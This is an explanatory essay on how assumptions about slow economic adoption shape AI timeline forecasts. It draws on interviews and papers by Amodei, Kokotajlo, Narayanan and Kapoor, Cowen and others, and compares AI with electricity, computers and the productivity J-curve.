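# Slow Economic Adoption as an Objection in AI Timeline Interviews

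## What the objection says and who raises it

A forecast of when artificial intelligence will transform the world combines a guess about when AI systems will be able to do most human work with a guess about how long firms, governments and households will then take to adopt them. Researchers, economists and company heads do much of their arguing about AI timelines in podcast interviews, where they often disagree about how long adoption will take. Some guests accept that very capable AI may arrive soon but still expect slow change, because firms must reorganise, laws must adapt, and the slowest parts of the economy hold back the rest.

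The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the question most bluntly in February 2026, when he asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether AI's modest effect on the economy so far is due to the economy or to AI itself. One segment of the interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), is titled "Is diffusion cope?" Diffusion means the spread of a technology into actual use by people, firms and governments, and "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. Patel suspected that whenever a model fails at something, people blame diffusion and insist that the model has the ability but customers are slow to use it. A few minutes earlier, Amodei had complained that people use "economic diffusion" as a buzzword to argue that AI won't progress, or that its progress won't matter. Both admirers and doubters of current AI were therefore using diffusion to support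 their views.

### The capability date and the impact date

The capability date is when an AI system that can do a given kind of work first exists. The impact date is when that system's effects show in output, jobs or daily life. The adoption lag is the time between AI being able to do something and people widely using it for that.

Two guests might both expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, in 2028, but disagree about how long it will then take to transform the world. If one assumes a lag of 2 years and the other a lag of 25, they will date the transformation to 2030 and 2053. A listener would take them for an enthusiast and a sceptic about AI, though they differ only about the economy. A third guest who expects AGI in 2048 and a lag of 5 years would also answer 2053, and would seem to agree with the second guest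 despite disagreeing about both AGI's arrival and the lag.

In June 2025, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025) brought together Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Two months earlier, in Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander had presented a scenario with AGI in 2027 and perhaps superintelligence in 2028. Narayanan told the Bankless audience that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, and Kokotajlo agreed, but for a different reason. Narayanan meant that AI changes society over decades, while Kokotajlo meant that AI systems would be improving very fast inside the companies during 2027 and that the outside economy would follow in 2028. An ordinary-looking 2027 would therefore not be evidence for either view.

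Guests also mean different things by AGI. Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any computer interface that a digital worker can. When Patel interviewed the forecasters Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the standard was a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that a firm can give a job as it would a new employee, without redesigning the work. Erdil gave a date for an agent that could do "literally everything" people do remotely. Kokotajlo prefers to forecast superintelligence, which he defined in the debate as AI that is at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant intellectual task.

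All of those terms describe capability. "Transformative AI" means AI whose effects on society are on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so a forecast of it already includes a lag for adoption. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed six things people may mean when they talk about timelines, including the arrival of a system, its impact in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. In a scenario like Kokotajlo's, that point could come before most of the economy has changed, which helps explain why people worried about losing control of AI are often less interested in the lag than economists are.

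### Three claims that interviews run together

The most common form of the objection is that AI's economic impact will come long after the capability. Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a version of it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal," and they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, as the effects of those technologies did. They describe four stages, the slowest of which is the adaptation of laws and business models. Such a lag would delay AI's effects but not necessarily shrink them, so someone could expect both a 25-year lag and explosive economic growth at the end of it.

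A separate claim is that bottlenecks cap the growth AI can cause in any one year, however capable it becomes. A bottleneck is an input or step that does not improve and so limits the gain from improving the others. The economist Tyler Cowen made this argument when Patel interviewed him at a conference in 2024. He said that as an economy gains a great deal of intelligence, its other constraints limit it more, so each further unit of intelligence is worth less. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and offer 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. At that rate an economy doubles in 14 to 18 years. At 20 to 30 percent, the range people usually mean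 by "explosive growth", it doubles in less than four. A strict cap would hold indefinitely, but Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so theirs covers only a limited period. They also describe long lags, so their argument partly overlaps with the claim about delay.

The remaining claim is that slow deployment delays capability itself, because AI must learn from real use. Of the three claims, only this one moves the capability date, so only this one is strictly an objection to short AI timelines. Narayanan came close to making it in the Bankless debate. He said that human chess players are limited by computing ability, so machines could far surpass them. In most tasks, he argued, the limit is knowledge of the world, and getting knowledge that humans don't yet have takes real interaction and experiments on people, which an AI can't speed up by thinking faster. Kokotajlo accepted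 that a superintelligence would still have to learn from real-world data, but thought it would need less of it than humans do.

On a related point, Patel told Amodei that a human video editor becomes far more useful after months of learning what Patel and the audience like, but the models he had tried did not improve that way. Amodei answered that a sufficiently good model could read the earlier interviews and the history of edits and ask the staff questions. He thought broad training, plus what a model learns from the material it is given, might be enough for the "country of geniuses", and he saw a good chance that learning on the job would be solved within a year or two.

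Patel's complaint is that AI lacks an ability, which is an argument about adoption only if AI has to acquire that ability in real jobs. Amodei doubts that it does, so he can predict early capability while conceding that adoption takes time. He also said that deployment was being held back because models were not yet reliable enough at operating a computer. On his account, some of what looks like slow adoption is a shortfall in the AI.

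### Where the guests stand

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams lists "imminent superintelligence" and "imminent transformation" as separate beliefs, even though many people in AI safety hold both. Separating them gives two axes: how soon the capability arrives and how quickly the impact follows. The table gives each guest's forecast as of the interview or essay in the last column.

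| Guest | Capability | Impact once capability exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | Soon; would not be shocked if AI beat human experts within three years | Slow; about 30 years to replace sectors that fail to use AI | Patel, 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Soon; AGI in 2027, perhaps superintelligence in 2028 | Fast; about a year from superintelligence to a fully automated economy | Patel, April 2025; Bankless, June 2025 |
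| Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu | Late; drop-in remote worker around 2045 (Erdil), about five years or 20 percent sooner (Besiroglu) | Explosive growth | Patel, April 2025 |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | No date; they dispute the idea of superintelligence | Slow; decades | Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025; Bankless, June 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Soon; even odds within one to three years, 90 percent within ten | Fast, not instant; one or two years, at most five, until trillions of dollars in revenue | Patel, February 2026 |

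The impact column mixes measures, which matters when comparing the guests. Amodei estimated when AI companies would earn trillions of dollars. That could happen well before Kokotajlo's fully automated economy and without the growth rates Cowen argued against. Cowen's remark about human experts came up in a conversation about economics questions.

Cowen reached his position by deferring to different specialists on AI's capabilities and its economic impact. He told Patel that most economists are "out to lunch" about strong AI, so he trusts the people building it to judge its capabilities. But he thinks those builders are "basically totally wrong" about how technologies spread, so he trusts people who study that to judge the impact, and he expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Kokotajlo doesn't accept this division of expertise. He told Patel that most people following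 the field had underestimated the spread of AI as well as its technical progress, and gave the example of the economist Robin Hanson, who had bet that AI revenue would stay under a billion dollars.

Erdil and Besiroglu are the easiest to misread, because their late date has little to do with slow adoption by customers. Besiroglu argued that AI still lacked several abilities, including staying coherent over long tasks and acting autonomously. Over the previous decade or so, developers had increased the computing power behind the largest training runs by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A major new ability, such as game-playing, language or reasoning, had appeared about once every three years, or once per three orders of magnitude. He thought computing power could grow by perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude before the spending became a sizeable share of world output.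 This forecast is entirely about AI, and once AI has the missing abilities, the pair expect the explosive growth that Cowen rules out. They disagree with Cowen on both axes, but all three would have given much the same answer to a question only about growth before 2030.

Narayanan and Kapoor are hard to place on the capability axis. Narayanan expects AI to become superhuman at many individual things, but he disputes that this adds up to a general superiority that speeds everything else up. Kokotajlo replied that his definition requires only a slight edge over the best humans, and Narayanan asked why a slight edge should cause a dramatic acceleration. Kokotajlo answered that AIs would have an advantage in speed and numbers as well as quality, with very many copies running at perhaps 30 times human speed. He added that in many fields the best people already work several times faster than ordinary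 professionals. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and explained why they find it hard to locate a middle ground between their view and Kokotajlo's. Amodei claims to hold such a middle position, describing a "middle world" of very fast but not instant change.

### Who has changed their forecast

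Kokotajlo's AGI forecast moved later and then earlier again. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. By September 2025 Kokotajlo was telling Luisa Rodriguez, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that AGI could come by 2029. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

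The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that an AGI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only a slight further shortening of the forecasts.

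The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. With such AI, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI itself. Both forecasts are about what AI will be capable of, so someone who believes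 in a 25-year lag could accept the whole update and still not expect the full economic effect until after 2050.

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has also moved, though less far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. His earlier date of 2045 covered only remote jobs, so the shift is larger than it looks if "full automation" includes physical work. Erdil put the chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years at 10 to 20 percent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. The term means a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI research using a fixed stock of chips. More movement may follow, because Erdil now expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store by 2027, and Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that an AI able to finish an unfamiliar new video game would be a substantial reason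 to update. Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Patel has shifted too and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Narayanan still holds the thesis but now states its condition more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July that the normal-technology framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that recursively improves itself. Even then, he saw no laboratory milestone that would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later note, he predicted that AI could take over every task in most cognitive jobs without an abrupt break, because people would still do the work between the tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

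## Why the normal-technology view expects decades

Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades because each of their four stages takes time and because electricity and computers got off to a slow start. Neither reason depends much on how fast AI improves. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they told the new converts that they might have misunderstood it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect impacts to come slowly even if capabilities improve quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

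### Four stages, followed through the software industry

Narayanan laid out the stages in the debate with Kokotajlo, which Bankless recorded for its Limitless Podcast, and used software engineering as his example.

Invention means better methods and more capable models, such as language models that can write code. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers slow invention by concentrating on popular ideas. For example, the field neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more difficulty gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. This limit on invention is probably the weakest of the proposed limits, given METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI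 methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Developers then have to turn the capability into a product, in this case a code editor with a language model built in. Narayanan told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly in 2025 that people expect software to behave the same way every time, and that developers are still working out how to meet that expectation with an unreliable technology. High reliability is hard to reach because errors accumulate over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and can't notice and repair its own errors, will finish a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, the figure is 82 percent.

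Once a product exists, people have to learn what to do with it. A programmer who can now make a simple app by describing it still has to find out which jobs are safe to hand over and how the tool tends to fail. Narayanan thinks people learn this at human speed, however good the model is.

Adaptation is the slowest stage. A business software company today writes one product and sells it to thousands of clients, who arrange their own procedures around it. Narayanan argues that if AI could write software of that size from a prompt, it would make no sense to sell everyone the same thing. Developers would talk to each client, find out what a team or even one person needs, and generate it on the spot. The company would have to change how it charges and what its engineers do, and clients would have to get good at describing their own work. He told O'Reilly that these changes will take decades and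 that their pace has little to do with how quickly AI improves.

Kokotajlo agreed in the debate that there is a lag, because people need time to build companies around a new technology and to integrate it into everything, but he put it at about a year once superintelligence exists. The four stages explain why there should be a delay and what people will be doing during it, but not how long it will last, so evidence for decades has to come from elsewhere. In software, a new company can also start with the new business model and take customers from the old ones without waiting for anyone to adapt.

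### Evidence from AI already in use

In slides for the World Bank, based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan matched each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for invention, surveys for early use, and economic indicators for adaptation. For products, he proposed "uplift studies", which measure how much a tool helps professionals with realistic work. He and Kapoor think the AI community keeps overestimating AI's impact because it treats benchmark scores as measures of usefulness.

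Legal work is the favourite example of people who hold the normal-technology view. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Researchers can easily test whether a model sorts legal requests into the right area of law, since each request has a correct answer, but not whether it drafts a good filing, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Automating the filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting, so models tend to score best on the tasks whose automation would matter least.

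In June 2026 Kapoor gave the example of a lawyer whose use of AI stays limited because of its error rate, even though the models have improved. The reason may be that a lawyer who signs a brief has to check every citation in it, which takes about as long whether five are false or one is. A model that makes a fifth as many errors therefore saves hardly any extra time. The lawyer saves substantially more time when errors are so rare that checking is unnecessary, or when another tool can do it. This supports Kapoor's point that better models don't necessarily lead to more use. But it also suggests that use could stay flat for years and then rise quickly once the models are reliable enough, which is less gradual than the change he and Narayanan usually describe.

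An error rate is also a shortcoming of the AI, so it affects the capability date, and a good enough model would remove it. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three obstacles that would remain, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarises as regulatory barriers, adversarial dynamics and the errors of human oversight. The adversarial problem is that, even with a model that never makes a mistake, both sides in a lawsuit may respond to cheaper documents by producing more of them, leaving neither client better off.

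Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest uptake where errors have serious consequences. In earlier work, they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on regression, a decades-old statistical technique, and none used modern methods such as transformers, the design behind today's language models. As an example of the risk, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a maker of hospital software. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the test data it was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis. It couldn't do that for patients who hadn't been diagnosed yet.

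"AI as Normal Technology" also cites self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars learned by a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely speed it up by putting thousands of bad drivers on the road. The example is good evidence that learning from the real world can be slow, but poor evidence about adoption, since for most of that time no car was good enough to adopt.

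Even trivial uses of AI can be risky for the company responsible. In the debate, Narayanan brought up the customer service chatbot that gave an Air Canada passenger wrong information. The passenger sued, and the airline had to pay compensation. Narayanan expects such liability to force companies to find ways of controlling AI before they use it for anything important. He noted that a startup was already selling insurance against chatbot mistakes. Kokotajlo agreed that companies were being cautious in 2025, but doubted that they would stay cautious once the systems were far more profitable and governments feared falling behind China.

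Radiology comes closer to isolating the adoption lag. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In *Beyond Superintelligence* (Singh and Kapoor, 2025), a Carnegie India podcast, Kapoor cited the enduring demand for radiologists as a sign that AI mostly assists people instead of replacing them. Narayanan noted in his slides that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, and apparently not because anyone has identified something that radiologists do better than AI. He took this as a hint that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Still, employment is an imperfect measure of adoption, because hospitals could use AI on every scan and keep hiring radiologists if cheaper scans led doctors to order more of them.

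The essay reports that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. It converts that share of hours into an increase in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The increase is a quarter of the share of hours, so the calculation is based on the assumption that AI makes an assisted hour 25 percent more productive. This is a one-time rise in the level of productivity, which would add to annual growth only while use kept spreading.

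Narayanan made the same point on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, in April 2025. According to the technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Narayanan put the intensity of use at about one hour per working week. He guessed that by 2027 people using AI might go from three hours a week to five, but added that his numbers might be off. If AI raised output by 25 percent in each added hour, two more hours in a 40-hour week would raise a user's output by 1.25 percent. Testing the forecast therefore requires measuring both hours of use and the gain per hour, since either can change. The 2024 usage figures cover chatbots that answered questions. An agent that works alone for an afternoon takes up very little of its user's time, so hours of use may understate what it contributes.

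Narayanan and Kapoor also question whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies did. AI reached the 40 percent within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20 percent within three years. These figures come from a study by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, which the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) also cites for its comparison with PCs and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a PC was expensive, while a chatbot costs little or nothing, and that someone who bought a PC probably used it for more hours. They think AI may well have spread more slowly when measured by how intensively people use it.

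Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists that figure as a main piece of evidence for people who expect rapid diffusion. The chart compares ChatGPT with social networks, which are useless until other people join, with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first, and with Netflix, which required a subscription. It also stops after two months, and they say that a year later ChatGPT had only doubled to 200 million users. They use the phrase "deployment is not diffusion" to mean that giving people access to a tool doesn't make them use it.

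Some of what looks like human slowness is bad product design, which a company can fix for hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor's most striking example of slow adoption shows this. OpenAI began releasing "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in the autumn of 2024. Almost a year later, Narayanan told O'Reilly, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7 percent of its paying users were using them on a given day. He called this an exact illustration of how slowly people change their habits. But GPT-5 came with a switch that chose the reasoning model automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use then rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because OpenAI had removed a menu that most of them ignored.

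### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

The case for decades rests on history, above all the electrification of factories. Edison demonstrated the light bulb in 1879 and opened the Pearl Street generating station in New York in 1882. In a 1990 study, the economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years afterwards.

Early on, factory owners who bought electric motors usually put them where the steam engine had been. One large engine had driven the whole building through shafts and belts, so machines stood wherever the shafts ran, and replacing the engine changed little else. The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, and they rebuilt their factories around production lines. They also had to change how they hired and trained, because workers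 now had more autonomy. Firms across many industries had to work all of this out by experiment.

A good part of the 40-year delay also came from waiting for old factories to wear out and for the new equipment to get better and cheaper. Owners had little reason to scrap steam-driven plants that still worked. By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and only a little over half in the early 1920s, when the productivity gains arrived.

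David wrote about electricity to explain a puzzle about computers, now called the Solow paradox. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, more than 20 years after the first microprocessor. As with electricity, the firms that reorganised gained most. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of AI in US banks, cites Brynjolfsson and Hitt's finding that companies which combined computers with decentralised decision-making had productivity gains three to five times larger than those that only bought computers.

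The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson generalized this pattern as the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning how everyone works, and output falls to $9 million. Accountants treat the redesign as a running cost, so measured productivity falls 10 percent, even though the ten employees are building something of lasting value. When they finish, the same 100 employees produce $12 million a year. Measured productivity jumps, but the jump is overstated because accountants never counted the redesign as an investment. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a tilted letter J.

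The accounting error can be large. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports an estimate that by 2017 true total factor productivity, meaning output relative to all the labour and capital used, was 15.9 percent above the official figure. The paper adds that the lag can last 20 to 30 years for a major technology.

The J-curve theory claims that benefits arrive late because reorganising takes time, and that statisticians miss investments firms are already making. Only the first claim supports a forecast of decades. If the problem is mostly measurement, the economy may be changing faster than the figures suggest. And since the theory predicts weak statistics early on, weak statistics can't show whether a boom is coming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes a similar point, that the absence of aggregate effects fits both slow integration and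 the bottom of a J-curve.

A better test is whether productivity at individual firms dips and then recovers, and some evidence suggests that it does. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), US Census Bureau data on early industrial users of AI show disruption to production in the short run and improvement in the medium run for most firms. The paper places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of its own J-curve, where developers use the tools but lack the habits of specifying and verifying work that would make them worthwhile.

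*The AI Transformation Gap Index* models the dip in a single firm by assuming that the firm bears most of the costs in the first 12 to 18 months and sees the value build up over 24 to 42 months. These figures are modelling choices, not measurements. If they are roughly right, a firm needs two to four years and an economy needs 20 to 30, so most of the historical delay must come from the time a working method takes to spread from the first firms to the rest. If firms copied each other faster, or new firms replaced old ones faster, the total would be much shorter even if each reorganisation took just as long.

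*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the technologies on a common clock.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Edison's lamp and Pearl Street station, 1879–82 | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | – |
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
| AI | AlexNet (image recognition), 2012 | GPT-2 (language model), 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

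By this measure, the wait between breakthrough and product fell from 14 years for electricity to six for computing, and was again six for AI. Getting from a product to a mass standard took about four years both times. The paper concludes that AI has spread quickly at work, but not at an unprecedented rate, and that firms are adopting it later than their workers, as happened with electricity and the PC. The dates are debatable. Few people used GPT-2 for work, and treating a later system as the first product would make AI look slower than computing.

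If ChatGPT is the equivalent of the IBM PC, then late 2026 corresponds to 1985, two years before Solow's remark, and the productivity boom of the mid-1990s would correspond to about 2036. Someone who uses this comparison should therefore not expect AI to show up much in the productivity statistics yet, but has no reason to expect the wait to last until 2050.

### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

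In 2024, Cowen told Patel that bottlenecks would keep AI from causing explosive growth. Patel asked what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who raised the same objection when told that growth would one day be ten or a hundred times faster and reach 2 percent a year. Cowen replied that they would agree, since he would tell the farmer it was going to take a long time and the farmer would say he didn't see it happening yet.

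Cowen concedes a lot with his joke about the farmer, whose argument would have been right for about 3,800 years and then wrong at the most important moment in economic history. A long record of slow growth is evidence that accelerations are rare, but it doesn't rule out another one or rebut a specific reason to expect one, such as machines that do intellectual work. Later in the interview, Cowen replied more seriously that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate an economy takes about 47 years to double, so people living through even this acceleration might not have noticed it in any given year.

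The farmer example is a stronger objection to Cowen than to Narayanan and Kapoor. The latter two compare AI with technologies of the last 150 years, which arrived in economies that were already growing and changing. They also make no forecast for what comes after the world of advanced AI that they describe. At the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, they write, it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity. In effect, they accept that the farmer's method will eventually fail, but they are betting that it won't fail soon.

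When Patel suggested that AI is different because AIs can make more AIs, Cowen answered that the classical economists Malthus and Ricardo had analysed the same thing with humans, who also multiply. In their analysis, each additional person added less output because land and other inputs stayed scarce. Patel pointed out that the world now has billions more people, and many more ideas and industries as a result. Cowen granted that the classical economists had been too pessimistic, but thought they understood diminishing returns better than people in the Bay Area do. They are an odd precedent to choose, because they reasoned correctly about the bottlenecks they could see but missed the technical progress that was about to loosen them.

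Patel's other example was China, which grew at about 10 percent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. At that rate an economy grows about seventeenfold in 30 years. Patel asked where the bottlenecks were then. Cowen said China is in a mess now and is still a middle-income country, little richer per head than Mexico. Patel replied that he was asking about the decades of growth, not the present. Cowen then pointed out that China had started from an income of something like $200 a head.

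The stronger answer to the comparison with China is that China was catching up. It could buy machines that already worked, copy factories that other countries had spent a century designing, and sell the products to richer customers abroad. No country can copy an economy that runs on AI, because there isn't one yet. Electrification took so long partly because nobody knew what an electric factory should look like, and China's growth is weak evidence of how fast firms can work out the equivalent for AI.

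But China is relevant to a different part of the adoption argument, the idea that people and institutions can only change slowly. Hundreds of millions of Chinese left farms for factories and cities within a working lifetime, while the state rewrote much of its commercial law. They could do that because they knew roughly what they were changing to. People usually complain that AI's abilities exist but most firms are slow to use them, which is close to catch-up. Once a few firms have worked out how to run on AI, the rest will have something to copy, and Patel's comparison will become fairer than it is today. Even then, it would only partly support him, because China needed decades and grew at no more than half the rate that people call explosive.

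Others reject the whole class of comparisons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually, when something can start gradually and still be new in kind. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* identifies its biggest disagreement with the normal-technology view as its expectation that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years, after which it would be capable enough to make most arguments about what it can't do irrelevant. Kokotajlo has his own historical comparison, the wartime conversion of American car factories to building planes. The conclusions depend heavily on the choice of precedent, and the historical record includes too few technologies to settle which one fits.

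Historical adoption times are also measured from an earlier stage of a technology's development than the equivalent measure for AI. *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" as the time between the existence of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and the time when AI does even half of them, so the gap begins when the technology is already very good. David starts counting in 1882, but the electric motors that transformed factories in the 1920s were far better and cheaper than anything on sale in the 1880s, and so was the supply of power. Part of those 40 years therefore came before the point at which a diffusion gap would begin. Someone who adds 40 years of electrification, or 25 years of computing, to a forecast for AGI is counting some of the technical progress twice.

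The remaining time includes a lot of physical installation, where AI has an obvious advantage. Electricity needed power stations, cables and new factories. The internet needed expensive PCs, then phone lines and websites. AI reaches people through devices and networks they already have, and a company can offer a new model to all its customers on the day it is ready. O'Reilly, in his account of the interview, put more weight on physical limits than Narayanan did, and listed chips, data centres and electric power. Those limits affect how much AI the world can run, but they don't require each customer to rebuild anything before starting.

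Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has removed one bottleneck and "probably made diffusion slightly faster". They recall that in the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet at work or at a friend's house before they could afford it at home, and learned to use it while it slowly improved. Now everyone has to decide about each new AI feature as soon as they hear of it. They argue that this makes adoption feel much faster than it is, because people usually decide not to bother.

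"Slightly" is hard to defend as a general estimate. If David is right that owners kept their steam plants because scrapping them didn't pay, the cost of equipment explains a large share of the delay in electrification, and most office work has no equivalent of the steam plant. The analogy still applies to the time firms need to discover and copy new ways of working, which could be many years. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thought this might take longer for AI than for earlier technologies, since AI may need more complementary inventions and more regulation.

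Narayanan and Kapoor argue that earlier software has already captured many of the easy gains in the economy AI is entering. When they look closely at how a particular industry works, they say, the parts that AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks.

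## Whether slow sectors hold back the whole economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about bottlenecks concerns single industries. Tyler Cowen makes a similar argument about the whole economy, forecasting that AI will add about half a percentage point to annual growth. He gave his reasons in the 2024 conference interview, released in January 2025, when Patel asked him why AI won't produce growth of 20 percent or more.

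### How Cowen gets to half a percentage point

His first premise is that about half of the US economy will be bad at using AI. He guessed that government consumption is 18 percent of the economy, health care almost 20 percent and education 6 or 7 percent, and he added the nonprofit sector without giving a figure. Adding these up counts some spending twice, because most schools are public and many hospitals and universities are nonprofits. In a 2026 podcast episode from the software company Sana, *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he put the sluggish part at 40 percent or more, perhaps 50.

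The second premise is that these sectors will need about 30 years to adopt AI. A university that fails to use AI won't go out of business next year, and Cowen thinks that in many cases startups will have to displace existing institutions, which can take a generation. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the written version of his argument, Cowen (2025) suggested that doubters sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting. That example is anecdotal, and the 30-year figure is a judgement based on earlier technologies such as electricity.

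He uses clean water to illustrate his remaining premise, that other constraints limit what extra intelligence can do. He told Patel that most of sub-Saharan Africa still has no reliable supply, although the intelligence needed to provide one isn't scarce. He thinks rich countries are closer to that position than their people would like to believe, and will have plenty of machine intelligence but too little of other things, such as energy.

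The water example shows that know-how isn't enough and that adoption can lag by more than a century. But poor countries mostly lack money, equipment and governments that can build and maintain pipes. Countries that have those things got clean water long ago, and their firms are likely to use AI first. If AI made engineering and construction much cheaper, it would supply part of what poor countries lack. So the example is better evidence of slow change where institutions are weak than of a limit on American growth.

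Cowen calls the half point "very much a guess". It would raise US growth from about 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, making income about 16 percent higher after 30 years than otherwise, and about 22 percent higher after 40. He told Patel that this would transform the entire world, though 16 percent seems small for such a change. He expects it partly because he thinks growth statistics miss what is really new. If someone invents a cure for pancreatic cancer, its price falls from infinity to a finite sum, and statisticians have no good way to turn that into a growth rate. So one could accept his GDP forecast and still expect enormous changes in medicine.

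He bases the size of the boost on the late 1990s. He told Sana that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998, so a gain of that size is possible. He agrees that AI is far better than the software of that time, but says that human adoption sets the limit. The precedent is more favourable to AI than he suggests. *Understanding AI and Productivity*, from the Washington think tank EIG, puts productivity growth at nearly 3 percent a year over the whole boom, from 1995 to 2004, compared with about 1.5 percent in the previous two decades. Computers didn't cause all of that acceleration. But if much weaker technology added more than half a point despite the same slow institutions, it isn't clear why those institutions would limit AI to half a point.

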